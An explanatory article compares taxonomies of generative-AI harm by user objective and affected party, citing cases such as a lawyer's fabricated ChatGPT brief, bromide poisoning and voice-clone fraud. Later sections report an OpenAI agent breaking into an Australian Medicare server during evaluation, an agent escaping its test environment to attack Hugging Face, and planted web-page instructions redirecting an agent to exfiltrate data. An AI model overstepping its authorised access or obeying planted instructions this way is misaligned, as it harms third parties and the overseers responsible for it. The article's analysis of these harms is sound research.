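# Classifying harmful uses of generative AI by what the user wants and who is harmed

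## Two questions about a harmful use: what the user wanted and who was hurt

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Lawyers use them to draft briefs, patients to look up symptoms, and fraudsters to imitate company executives. Some of these uses harm people. Researchers can classify the harms by what is wrong with the system, such as bias or a tendency to invent facts, or by what the user was trying to do and who was harmed.

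While handling a murder appeal, Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and filed a brief he had prepared with its help. The brief contained testimony from police officers and other witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt in September 2026 and fined him $5,000. The court also struck every brief in the appeal and appointed a public defender, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026).

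Aarons says he wanted a summary of a trial, an ordinary request for a lawyer. The result harmed both him and his client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence and whose new lawyer has to brief the appeal again. Cole (2026), in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal*, reports that by the August hearing Aarons had still not told Sandoval directly what had happened. Other people may have been harmed too. Bot Mutiny reports that the court listed four witnesses as fabricated and, separately, three people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, including Danny and Linda Stanton. Cole describes the Stantons as made up, but if they are real, a court filing attributed statements to them that they never made.

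### Harm, hazard and the people around a system

Harm is a loss or injury to people or their interests. A hazard comes before any harm. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a "source or situation with a potential for harm", a definition taken from an international engineering standard. The false summary on Aarons's screen was a hazard, and it would not have led to harm if he had checked it against the transcript. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The same false summary carries little risk in a law student's practice exercise and a great deal in a murder appeal.

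Misuse is deliberate use of a system in a way that may cause harm to others. Aarons called his filing "an honest mistake", and if it was, it was careless use, not misuse. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) draw much the same line in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a study of 499 publicly reported incidents. They call use malicious when a bad actor sets out to facilitate harm to others, and improper when someone gives an AI system a task that needs professional training and fails to review the output properly.

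The user objective is whatever the person using the system is trying to achieve, harmful or not. It doesn't determine how much blame the person deserves. One of the justices told Aarons that he had either "buried [his] head in the sand" about AI's errors or taken a gamble. These are different faults, but in either case his objective was a usable brief.

The affected party is whoever bears the harm. It can be the developer that trains the model, the company (often a different firm) that builds the model into a product, or the user who makes the request, on their own behalf or an employer's. It can also be a third party, meaning a person or organisation harmed by a use they took no part in, such as Sandoval or a woman whose face someone has pasted into a pornographic video. The last two possibilities are a group of people who share an interest, a culture or a place (Li and colleagues give the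 example of visual artists) and society, meaning the wider public and its institutions.

Whether the person harmed is the user matters in practice, because a user can read a warning, check an answer or stop using the product. Sandoval could do none of these things, and a disclaimer under ChatGPT's text box would have helped him only if Aarons had heeded it. Li and colleagues base an argument about accountability on this difference. People who choose the benefits of a technology normally take on its risks too, which gives them a reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker when the risks fall on people who never chose the technology.

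### One flaw, different remedies

A model property is a trait of the system, such as bias, skill at hacking, or a tendency to invent facts. Sorting harmful uses by property suits engineers because it helps them identify what to fix, and they can measure a property in the laboratory without knowing anything about the users. One repair can also prevent many kinds of harm. But a property alone doesn't determine who gets hurt, or whether anyone does.

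Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) work through the example of false information in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Testing a model can show that it is likely to produce factual errors. Whether those errors mislead anyone depends on who is using the system, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. Any damage to public knowledge depends on wider social conditions, such as whether there are fact-checkers and institutions that people trust for information.

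So consider fluent false text in the hands of three people.

A propagandist wants the model to produce a falsehood, so making the model more accurate doesn't prevent this use. If a developer stopped its model from ever inventing facts by mistake, the model would no longer add fictitious police officers to trial summaries. But unless it refused, it could still write a false story about a candidate for anyone who asked, and the story might be more convincing because the other details would be correct. The useful remedies are refusing the request, closing the account, and finding the fake profiles that spread the story.

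A patient who consults a chatbot wants the truth and may act on an error. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes one such patient, a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and spent three weeks in hospital. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3.

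The doctors acknowledged, in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that they never had the conversation log, so nobody knows exactly what was wrong with the answer the man got. The chatbot may have stated a falsehood, or it may have written something true of bromide in another setting and left out that people shouldn't eat it. This uncertainty makes it impossible to sort the case by model property, but sorting it by use is easy because the man's aim (a healthier diet) and the victim (himself) are both on record.

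Better models do help people like him. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, though he found that their answers to common health questions now had gaps that a reader would not notice. But there is also evidence that a good model isn't enough. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a trial in which chatbots working alone on medical scenarios reached the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while members of the public who used chatbots on the same scenarios identified the condition in only 35% of cases. Most of that gap must come from what people tell the chatbot and how they interpret its replies, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

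The editorial therefore proposes remedies that go beyond fixing the software, including better development and training, regulation, disclaimers and publicity campaigns. Injured users can also sue. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a 2026 suit that alleges the company practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI might resist such claims by citing its terms of service. A spokesperson did so when a reporter asked about the man in the bromide case, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

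Unlike the patient, the lawyer has a professional duty to check, and a court can punish him for failing to. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in another case a New York federal judge ended the litigation because of false AI-generated citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered them. Li and colleagues point out that harms of this kind need both a model that invents something and a user who doesn't check, so removing either one would be enough. Courts have been trying to make users check, and judges have already sanctioned dozens of lawyers. The coverage has been so heavy that a New Mexico justice told Aarons that lawyers relying on AI's inventions was "an above-the-fold story every single day". Aarons had either missed the coverage or ignored it, which suggests that publicity is a weak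 remedy even for people whose job is to check sources.

### A grid of objectives and affected parties

The two questions form a grid, with user objectives as rows and affected parties as columns. The grid is a teaching device created for this reference, and no published scheme uses it in this form. It leaves out developers and deploying companies because, although they can also lose money and reputation, their main role in what follows is to prevent harm to others.

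| What the user wants | Harm to the user | Harm to a third party | Harm to a group | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To harm others | A would-be hacker runs AI-written malware and wrecks his own computer | A man makes a pornographic fake of a former partner | An activist posts fake videos that smear a group of voters | A covert network spreads false stories about a war |
| To gain money or attention, without caring who is hurt | A seller floods an online shop with machine-written books and loses his account | Fraudsters imitate an executive, and the company's staff send them money | Hopeful contributors swamp magazines with AI text; the magazines close to submissions and human writers lose an outlet | A website runs invented news for the advertising revenue, and readers grow unsure what to believe |
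| To harm oneself | A suicidal person asks a chatbot for dangerous information and gets it | That person's children lose a parent | Members of an online forum copy a starvation diet that one of them got from a chatbot | Crisis services face more emergencies than they can handle |
| To do an ordinary task | A man looking for a salt substitute poisons himself | A lawyer files an unchecked brief, and his client's appeal has to begin again | A teacher asks for pictures of criminals, and every face belongs to one ethnic group | Millions of people put the same question to the same chatbot and take away the same error |

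Li and colleagues found real incidents of non-consensual pornography, smears against voter groups, false stories about current events, impersonation of executives, and magazines being swamped. The salt substitute and the appeal are cases described above. The examples in the remaining cells are invented, and some are less plausible than others.

One event can occupy several cells in the same row, as the New Mexico brief does. Choosing the row is harder, but asking whether the user would be content if nobody got hurt helps separate the top two. A fraudster would be content to take money that no one missed, but someone who fakes pornography to humiliate a former partner would not be satisfied unless the picture humiliated them. Misuse covers both rows, because the fraudster also acts deliberately and knows that someone will lose money.

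The third row, self-harm, is easy to confuse with the first column, but a person can come to harm through a chatbot without having sought it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Nothing in that account puts him in the self-harm row. Mentioning suicide to a chatbot is also different from asking for help carrying it out. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, cites a 2025 company figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal thoughts to it in a given week. The review also cites a figure of 700 million weekly users, which would make that roughly a million people. An unknown share of them were presumably looking for comfort or a reason to stop.

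### Influence operations, stereotypes and over-trust

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to shape what a public believes or does. It belongs in the top row because it is deliberate, or in the second row when the operators are contractors who would push any message for a fee. The harm falls mainly on society, or on a group such as the voters the operators hope to mislead or discredit. A politician whose voice they fake is a third party. Warnings to users are useless because the user is the adversary.

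Stereotype exposure means meeting AI output that depicts a group in a fixed, oversimplified way. It usually follows an ordinary request, such as when someone wants a picture of a nurse for a slide and has no view about what nurses should look like. Two sets of people may be harmed. The group suffers representational harm, which comes from how others depict it or from being left out. Individuals may also be harmed if the pictures change the viewer's idea of who belongs in a job and the viewer then judges them by it, as could happen to a man applying for a nursing job. Inspecting the pictures can't establish whether they changed the viewer's mind. Remedies can also make the exclusion worse. Weidinger and colleagues note that filters against toxic language can remove more of some groups' content than others'. If a propagandist requests stereotypes on purpose, the case moves up to the top row.

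Over-trust is believing a system to be more reliable than it is. It tends to lead to over-reliance, which is acting on the system's output when it is wrong. Aarons did both. He assumed that ChatGPT's summary would be sound, partly, he told the court, because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research, and then he signed a brief he had not verified. In such cases the request is ordinary, and the harm falls on the user or on people who depend on the user, such as clients, patients or children. Too little trust can also do harm, as when a patient dismisses a correct warning, so lowering trust across the board isn't the solution. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use medical chatbots, describes the aim as calibration, with users confident enough to engage with the chatbot and critical enough to question it.

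### Whom a safety test protects

A safety evaluation measures the risk of harm from an AI system, or the harm it has already done. Weidinger and colleagues set out the usual steps. Evaluators pick a target, such as false medical advice, and turn it into something observable, perhaps the share of answers that a doctor would call dangerous. They then measure it and judge the result against a standard of what is safe enough. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation is never neutral because the first and last steps are value judgments.

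The grid shows that choosing what to test also means choosing whom to protect. A tester who plays a propagandist and counts refusals is protecting the public from the user. A tester who watches ordinary people try to diagnose themselves is protecting users from a model's confident answers and from their own trust in them. Vidgen and colleagues' benchmark makes part of this choice explicit by including prompts for typical, malicious and vulnerable users. These people's interests can conflict. If a chatbot declines every question about overdoses, it may protect a suicidal user, but it also gives no answer to a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets.

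Li and colleagues conclude from the incidents they studied that capability tests mostly protect the people who interact with a model, because invented facts are the failure that most often hurts users. Third parties, groups and society suffer mainly from what users decide to do. A developer that tests only for factual errors has therefore prioritized protecting people like Aarons over people like the woman in the faked video, whether or not it meant to.

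## Taxonomies built by reasoning and literature review

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting things into them. Researchers who build one for AI harms tend to start by reading existing lists, consulting experts, proposing categories and testing them on examples. Some of the resulting taxonomies have a category for what the user wants, some have categories for who is harmed, and a few cross the two, much as the grid does.

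### Malicious use as one risk among several

Weidinger and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of risks from language models in 2021, based on a literature review and expert workshops. They revised it in their 2023 paper, which also proposes a three-layer framework for safety evaluation. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) lists the revised version's six areas: representation and toxicity; misinformation; information and safety; malicious use; human autonomy and integrity; and socio-economic and environmental harms.

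Unlike the other categories, "malicious use" describes what somebody wants. "Misinformation" describes what the system produces, so a propagandist's false story about a candidate belongs under both. This overlap matters little in a checklist meant to keep developers from overlooking risks, but it matters a good deal for counting incidents, because two people could correctly file the same story under different categories. Hutiri and colleagues object that the taxonomy ties impersonation to fraud, when people also impersonate others to troll them or to swing an election. They add that a label as broad as "malicious use" gives little guidance on how to respond to these uses.

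Shelby and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research literature on algorithmic systems and sorted what they found by type of harm. Their five themes are:

- representational harm, when a system reinforces the low standing of a social group;
- allocative harm, when a marginalised group loses out on opportunities, resources or information;
- quality-of-service harm, when a system works worse for some groups than for others;
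- interpersonal harm, which damages relationships between people or communities;
- social system harm, which affects society at large.

The scheme partly identifies who is harmed, since three of its themes concern groups and one concerns society, but it leaves out what the user wants. It would therefore class a man faking a nude picture of his former wife and a chatbot designed to help persuading a couple to separate as the same interpersonal harm, although the remedies have almost nothing in common. Hutiri and colleagues note that the scheme addresses predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, which makes the omission easier to understand. An employer who uses such software usually just wants to hire someone, so classifying by objective is less useful.

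### Ferrara's matrix of harms and intentions

In *GenAI Against Humanity*, Ferrara (2024) classifies deliberate abuse in a matrix that crosses four types of harm with three intentions.

"Harm to the person" covers identity theft, breaches of privacy and defamation. "Financial and economic damage" includes fraud and market manipulation. "Information manipulation" covers fake news and other deceptive content, and "societal, socio-technical, and infrastructural damage" includes threats to democracy, social cohesion and technological systems. On the other axis, "deception" means misleading people or organisations, as in scams and impersonation. "Propaganda" promotes a political, ideological or commercial agenda. "Dishonesty" conceals or misrepresents the truth for personal gain, competitive advantage or another ulterior motive. Ferrara classifies impersonation for identity theft under both harm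 to the person and deception, and fake news campaigns under both information manipulation and propaganda.

This is more useful than a single category of malicious use, because a defender can see that one intention leads to several kinds of damage. But the three intentions are hard to tell apart. Ferrara files fake product reviews under deception, even though a business that posts them also fits his definition of dishonesty, which is misrepresenting the truth for competitive advantage. Deception is normally a means to another goal. A fraudster deceives to get money and a propagandist to win support, so knowing that someone is deceiving people reveals little about what would make them stop. Some abusers don't need to deceive anyone. A man who circulates a pornographic fake to humiliate a former partner may succeed even if every viewer knows that it's fake. Ferrara accepts that his three intentions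 don't cover every motive.

The matrix also has no place for users who mean no harm, though Ferrara's own examples include them. His example under information manipulation is someone who asks a model for natural remedies for a heart condition and receives dangerous suggestions, which puts that person in much the same position as the man who ate bromide. His example under societal damage is someone who asks about different cultures and receives stereotypes, which is stereotype exposure after an ordinary request. Neither request suggests malice, so Ferrara seems to have found it hard to leave out ordinary use even though he set out to map abuse.

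### How a victim comes into contact with the system

Hutiri and colleagues studied speech generators, which turn text or a recording into synthetic speech, often in a particular person's voice. They collected 35 incidents reported between 2019 and 2023 and tried to label them with existing taxonomies, but the categories didn't fit. So they borrowed the idea of a pathway to harm from environmental risk assessment, where it means the chain of events that has to happen before anyone gets hurt. Their pathways combine the affected party's exposure to the system with the responsible party's intent.

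They distinguish four kinds of exposure. The last example in the table is invented; the others come from incidents that they describe.

| Exposure of the affected party | Types of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the subject of the system | Having to "say" words one never said; losing control of one's own voice | Voice actors whose recordings companies used to train a model |
| Interacts with the system | Being deceived or otherwise affected by a synthetic voice | Police officers who believe a fake bomb threat |
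| Suffers due to the system, perhaps without ever encountering it | Economic, physical, cultural or social harm; harm to reputation or mind | A family whose home the police storm after a fake call |
| Is excluded from the system | Stereotyping, erasure, homogenisation | Speakers of a dialect that no synthetic voice uses |

The responsible party is either a creator, who puts resources into training a system, or a deployer, who uses an existing one with little or no further training. Either may or may not intend harm. Deployers who intended harm were motivated by fraud, lawlessness, trolling, electoral sway or polarisation. Deployers who did not intend harm were adding a feature to a product, giving a voice to a narrative or entertaining people. Creators who caused harm unintentionally sought entertainment or excessive profit. Hutiri and colleagues found nobody who had built a speech generator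 to do harm, so they listed no motives for creators who intended it.

Hutiri and colleagues' best example is swatting, in which an anonymous caller, here using a synthetic voice, sends armed police to an innocent person's home. The residents may be injured or traumatised without ever hearing the voice. The officers are harder to classify because the caller deceives them and they then do the harm themselves. Hutiri and colleagues count them as both affected and responsible. False calls also harm the public by tying up the police. A form that allowed only one victim and one culprit per incident would leave out most of these effects and roles.

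Whether people have contact with the system affects which remedies can work for them, as in the New Mexico appeal. An officer who takes the call could ring back to check, but the family at home and the voice actor have nothing to check.

The line between intended and unintended harm is less satisfactory. In several incidents, companies used voice actors' recordings to train models, sometimes under contracts signed in 2005 or 2016, long before anyone could clone a voice this way. Hutiri and colleagues call this profiteering, defined as pursuing excessive profit whatever the consequences for society, and classify the harm as unintended. They classify fraud as intended harm, although a fraudster's attitude is rather similar. The distinction is defensible because a fraudster gains only if somebody loses, whereas the companies could have paid the actors properly and still had a product. The grid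 puts both in its second row, but a regulator might want to separate them, since better contract law would help the actors but would not reduce fraud.

### Cause without a victim

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository catalogues 1,612 risks drawn from 65 earlier taxonomies, according to *ASTRA*, a risk framework for India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026). The repository's compilers sort the risks by cause and into seven main domains.

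The causal scheme classifies risks by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent (whether the outcome was intended) and timing (whether the risk arises before or after the system's release). It does not record who suffers the harm, so a fake voice used to rob a pensioner and a fake video used to smear a minority both count as human, intentional and after release. The entity category does, however, allow for an AI system as the cause, which the grid does not. The grid is based on the assumption that a user's aim sets events in motion, and that may not hold for AI systems that act on their own.

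Aggarwal and colleagues themselves return to sorting by the system's flaws. They count a problem as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A malicious deepfake is a design flaw under this test because better safeguards might have blocked the request. Deliberate use of autonomous weapons in war falls outside the category because the system is working as designed. But the user intends harm in both cases, and the image generator may also be doing what its user asked. The cases differ in what the designer wanted. A police force or a bank could not tell from this classification that someone chose to attack.

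### Agents and a longer list of victims

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of the harm that agents cause, starting from the intention of the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent. An operator is malicious if they seek the harmful outcome and benign otherwise. A benign operator may still be careless, and may still be responsible for the harm.

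When the operator is benign, Chocron and colleagues sort by the source of the failure:

- The agent may go wrong by itself. They imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers.
- The operator may set it up badly, as when a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends another firm's service millions of queries an hour.
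- Something in the environment may redirect it. An agent reads a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions, and starts sending data to the attacker.

When the operator is malicious, the taxonomy classifies uses by what the agent attacks: computer systems, individuals (as in a romance scam), collectives (for example, through a network of fake accounts), shared resources such as open encyclopaedias, or other AI systems.

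The scheme classifies by both intention and victim, but it records the victim only when the operator is malicious, so the harassed customers have no category of their own. This asymmetry comes from the taxonomy's purpose, which is to help trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. Chocron and colleagues want to do this by planting distinctive content where the agent will read it and asking the AI company to search its logs. Intention matters because a malicious operator will try to filter the content out, and the target matters because it determines where an investigator can plant it. A bank or a charity that wanted to know which people agents hurt by accident would need to add categories for the victims of operators who aren't malicious.

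The web page with planted instructions is hard to place in any classification based on user objectives, because the attacker wants to steal while the user wants something ordinary. Recording only the user's aim would make the theft look accidental.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) goes furthest in classifying victims. It lists 66 types of harm in eleven categories and seven classes of entity that can suffer them: individual humans, groups, institutions, non-human life, natural systems, built and technological systems, and abstract social constructs. The last class would be useful for classifying influence operations, because it separates damage to democratic norms from damage to the shared methods, such as journalism, by which people establish what is true. The grid combines both as harm to society. The taxonomy also covers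 the dead, whose reputation or identity others can misuse. Hutiri and colleagues describe an example, social media videos in which synthetic voices of murdered children recount their own deaths.

Khan and Prithula deliberately leave out the objective. They accept that who did the harm matters for blame, but argue that the class of victim is more central to a harm's moral weight. That may be right as ethics, but a safety team has to choose between warning users and banning them, and a harm's moral weight doesn't determine which would work.

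Their evidence for the scheme is mostly argument. They removed each category in turn and judged whether the remaining ones still covered every morally important harm. They report that every harm in a public collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents fits a category, and they also tried the scheme on harms from 16 works of science fiction. They then scored how strongly eleven ethical theories condemn each category and tested statistically whether the average score differed from zero. Because none of the scores they assigned was zero, the test was almost certain to find a difference. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that the list is broad, but it doesn't show that a given harm fits in only one category.

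Official frameworks give less detail about who is harmed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, distinguishes harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and divides people into individuals, groups and society. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a monitor of AI incidents, categorises harms by type, severity, scope, geographic scale and features such as reversibility, according to Hutiri and colleagues. These categories help a government judge how large a problem is, but they don't distinguish a person who was using the system from one who had never heard of it.

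### A cloned voice in four schemes

Suppose a fraudster copies a young man's voice from a video he posted online. Pretending to be him, the fraudster phones his grandmother, says he is in jail and asks for bail money, and she transfers $5,000. Ferrara describes a real case from 2019, in which a British energy firm lost $243,000 to a fraud that used a synthetic voice to imitate its parent company's chief executive.

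| Scheme | The fraudster's aim | The people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Deception, or perhaps dishonesty, since he wanted personal gain | Financial damage (the grandmother); harm to the person (the grandson) |
| Hutiri and colleagues | Deploying a system to harm, with fraud as the motive | The grandson is the subject and has his voice taken; the grandmother interacts with the voice, is deceived and suffers a loss |
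| MIT causal scheme | Human, intentional, after release | Not recorded |
| Khan and Prithula | Not recorded | Two living individuals, one harmed by identity theft and the other by fraud |

The schemes differ most in how they treat the grandson. He lost no money and may not learn of the call for days, but someone has used his voice to rob his family. Hutiri and colleagues give him a separate label. He appears in Ferrara's matrix only if the labeller uses two cells for one event, and a labeller in a hurry would probably tick only "financial". The causal scheme has no place to record either victim.

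Overlooking the grandson would mean overlooking a remedy. A bank could protect the grandmother by delaying unusual transfers, and her family could agree on a password, but neither measure would stop someone from copying the grandson's voice. To prevent that, the company selling the cloning tool would have to check that the voice's owner has consented. Hutiri and colleagues argue that companies make such fraud cheap, quick and anonymous by selling voice cloning without adequate safeguards.

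The user's objective causes less disagreement, but some labels for it are more informative than others. "Intentional" applies both to a caller who wants an old woman's money and to a stalker who makes the same call to frighten her. Only "fraud" shows that the caller wants money, and therefore that blocking the payment would stop him.

### A breach that nobody requested

All four schemes can classify the fraudster because his aim is so closely connected to the harm. That connection is much weaker in a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

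The agent's assignment was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a public body. In the early hours of 19 June it turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information.

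The breach harmed a third party, Services Australia, which didn't know about the intruder on its server until September, when OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

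The user is harder to identify. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the events happened during "internal training and evaluation", so there was no customer. The closest thing to a user was OpenAI itself, which wanted the agent to complete some research and also wanted to train or test the agent. Neither aim required a break-in, and the company says the access was unauthorised.

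The case fits in the grid's row for ordinary tasks and column for third parties, the same cell as the New Mexico brief. But Aarons's objective largely explains what happened to his client, because he wanted a finished brief and filed one without checking it. OpenAI's objective explains very little beyond why the agent was looking for health data. A human researcher with the same assignment would normally have used the public tables or written to the agency to ask for more.

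A better explanation starts with two model properties: the agent's skill at finding a flaw in the server and its readiness to look for another way in when one was closed. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age, and could reach live government websites. Those conditions were for OpenAI to control as the developer, but the grid leaves developers out. Sorting by use therefore misses most of what one would want to fix. Sorting by model property works fairly well here, although it worked badly for the bromide case.

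User objectives are worth recording because of remedies such as warnings, account bans and court sanctions. These work on people, so there is little point in treating the agent as the user, even though it was trying to get the data. A harsher critic of OpenAI might move the case to the second row, for those who seek gain without caring who gets hurt. That would accuse the company of recklessness, and it would need evidence about what the company's staff foresaw.

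Ferrara's matrix has no cell for the breach because nobody intended to abuse anything. The taxonomy by Chocron and colleagues fits the breach best, as a case of a benign operator whose agent adopted a harmful intermediate goal, although one could equally blame the operator for leaving the safeguards off. Chocron and colleagues wrote with a similar event in mind, the 2026 intrusion in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the MIT scheme, the entity would be the AI and the timing would be before release, even though the victim was outside the company, but the intent category is debatable.

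For agents, the grid also needs to record who chose the harmful step. The user chose it in the voice fraud, an outsider chose it in the case of the planted instructions, and the agent chose it in the Medicare breach.

### How common each cell is, and whether two people would agree

A category of harm can make sense even if no real case fits it. Ferrara illustrates many of his categories with prompts that someone could type, and Khan and Prithula use science fiction to show that their list has room for strange harms. Neither kind of example shows how often people suffer these harms. The MIT repository's 1,612 entries record what researchers have written about, so a risk that interests them could have dozens of entries before it ever happened.

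Even real incidents are weak evidence of frequency if there are few of them. Hutiri and colleagues found no one who had built a speech generator in order to do harm. If one incident in fifty were of that kind, a random sample of 35 would contain none about half the time. Incidents that reach the press aren't a random sample either, since journalists would rather cover the cloning of a politician's voice than a grandson's. Other researchers have tried to get closer to actual use by deriving their categories of goals from reports of misuse.

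Agreement has to be tested separately, by having two people label the same incidents without conferring and comparing the results. The raw percentage of matching labels can make a scheme look more reliable than it is. If each person marks 90% of incidents as malicious, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If the two people agreed on 85% of the incidents, kappa would be about 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

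Hutiri and colleagues relabelled their incidents several times as they revised their categories. This makes the categories fit those incidents better, but someone who didn't help write the categories wouldn't know what each was meant to cover. Two such people could easily disagree about whether the Medicare breach was intentional, because one might be considering the agent's intent and the other OpenAI's.

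## Public reports: incident databases and users' own posts

An incident database collects public reports of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Researchers mostly use three: the AI Incident Database; the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC); and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Researchers can use these records to show that many kinds of harm have real victims. Estimating how many victims each kind has is much harder, because an event enters a database only if somebody noticed it, connected it with AI and made it public.

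### How an event becomes a coded incident

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) mentions a finance worker who transferred $25 million to scammers after a video call with AI-generated imitations of several colleagues. If a newspaper covers a fraud like this, someone can submit the story to the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, where people review it. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news stories about the same event. Researchers then merge duplicates, since one fraud can produce dozens of articles, and discard whatever doesn't meet their definition of an incident.

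A coder then reads the report and assigns labels from a codebook, a list of categories with rules for borderline cases. For the video call, the objective would be fraud and the affected party would be the worker's employer, though a careful coder might add the colleagues whose faces the scammers copied.

Li and colleagues took their 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of them practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. Marchal and colleagues did much the same. Neither team reports a kappa for its coders' agreement before discussion, so it's hard to tell how closely another team would reproduce their labels.

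News reports often leave out the outcome of an incident, so a codebook needs a rule for these cases. In one of Li and colleagues' incidents, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and nobody established whether the dog could have recovered. The coders assumed the worst case, that the decision was wrong, and recorded serious harm to the user. Under this rule, the totals count some hazards as harms.

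### What the users wanted

Marchal and colleagues produced the first large collection of real misuse sorted by goal. They gathered 191 cases from reports published on news sites, blogs and social media between January 2023 and March 2024. They included only deliberate misuse and left out accidents such as the bromide poisoning, so their collection can't show what share of all harm is deliberate.

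They recorded a goal for each case, such as fraud, and one or more tactics, meaning what the person did with or to the AI system. Tactics include impersonation and "sockpuppeting", the use of invented online personas. A strategy is a recurring combination of goal, tactic and target. In a celebrity scam advert, for example, the goal is fraud, the tactic is impersonation, and the person impersonated is someone potential investors recognise.

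Separating goals from tactics matters a good deal for sexual fakes of adults. Marchal and colleagues counted 22 uses of this tactic. The goal was harassment in 8 and profit in 11, mostly by people who sold fake videos of celebrities or charged customers to "undress" a photograph. So half of these uses may look malicious but belong in the grid's second row, among people who want money and don't care who gets hurt. A payment company could put a seller of such fakes out of business, but it couldn't stop a teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate to bully her.

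Marchal and colleagues report that shaping public opinion was the goal in 27% of cases, followed by profit (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). However, these percentages come from a table that counts tactics, and it lists 249 tactics across 191 cases. For example, a campaign that cloned a politician's voice, invented supporters and mass-produced posts would count three times.

The table's counts imply a range for the number of cases with each goal. Of the 66 counts for opinion, 20 are for impersonation. If each tactic is counted at most once per case, those 20 come from different cases, so between 20 and 66 cases had this goal. The same reasoning gives the other ranges.

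| Goal | Tactic counts | Share of the 249 counts | Possible share of the 191 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping opinion | 66 | 27% | 10–35% |
| Profit | 51 | 20% | 7–27% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% | 12–24% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 15% | 6–19% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% | 4–8% |

The ranges for the top three goals overlap, so fraud may have been more common than attempts to shape opinion. The research and testing category covers people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses, who would not normally count as misusers. Excluding them raises the share of attempts to shape opinion to 31% of the counts.

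The opinion category also includes more than influence operations, which are organised and usually covert. Alongside state-sponsored campaigns, it contains cases in which consultants invented flattering news stories for a Philadelphia sheriff's website and campaign staff depicted an Argentine presidential candidate as a soldier in battle. Marchal and colleagues list opinion manipulation among the goals that people may pursue without wanting to harm anyone.

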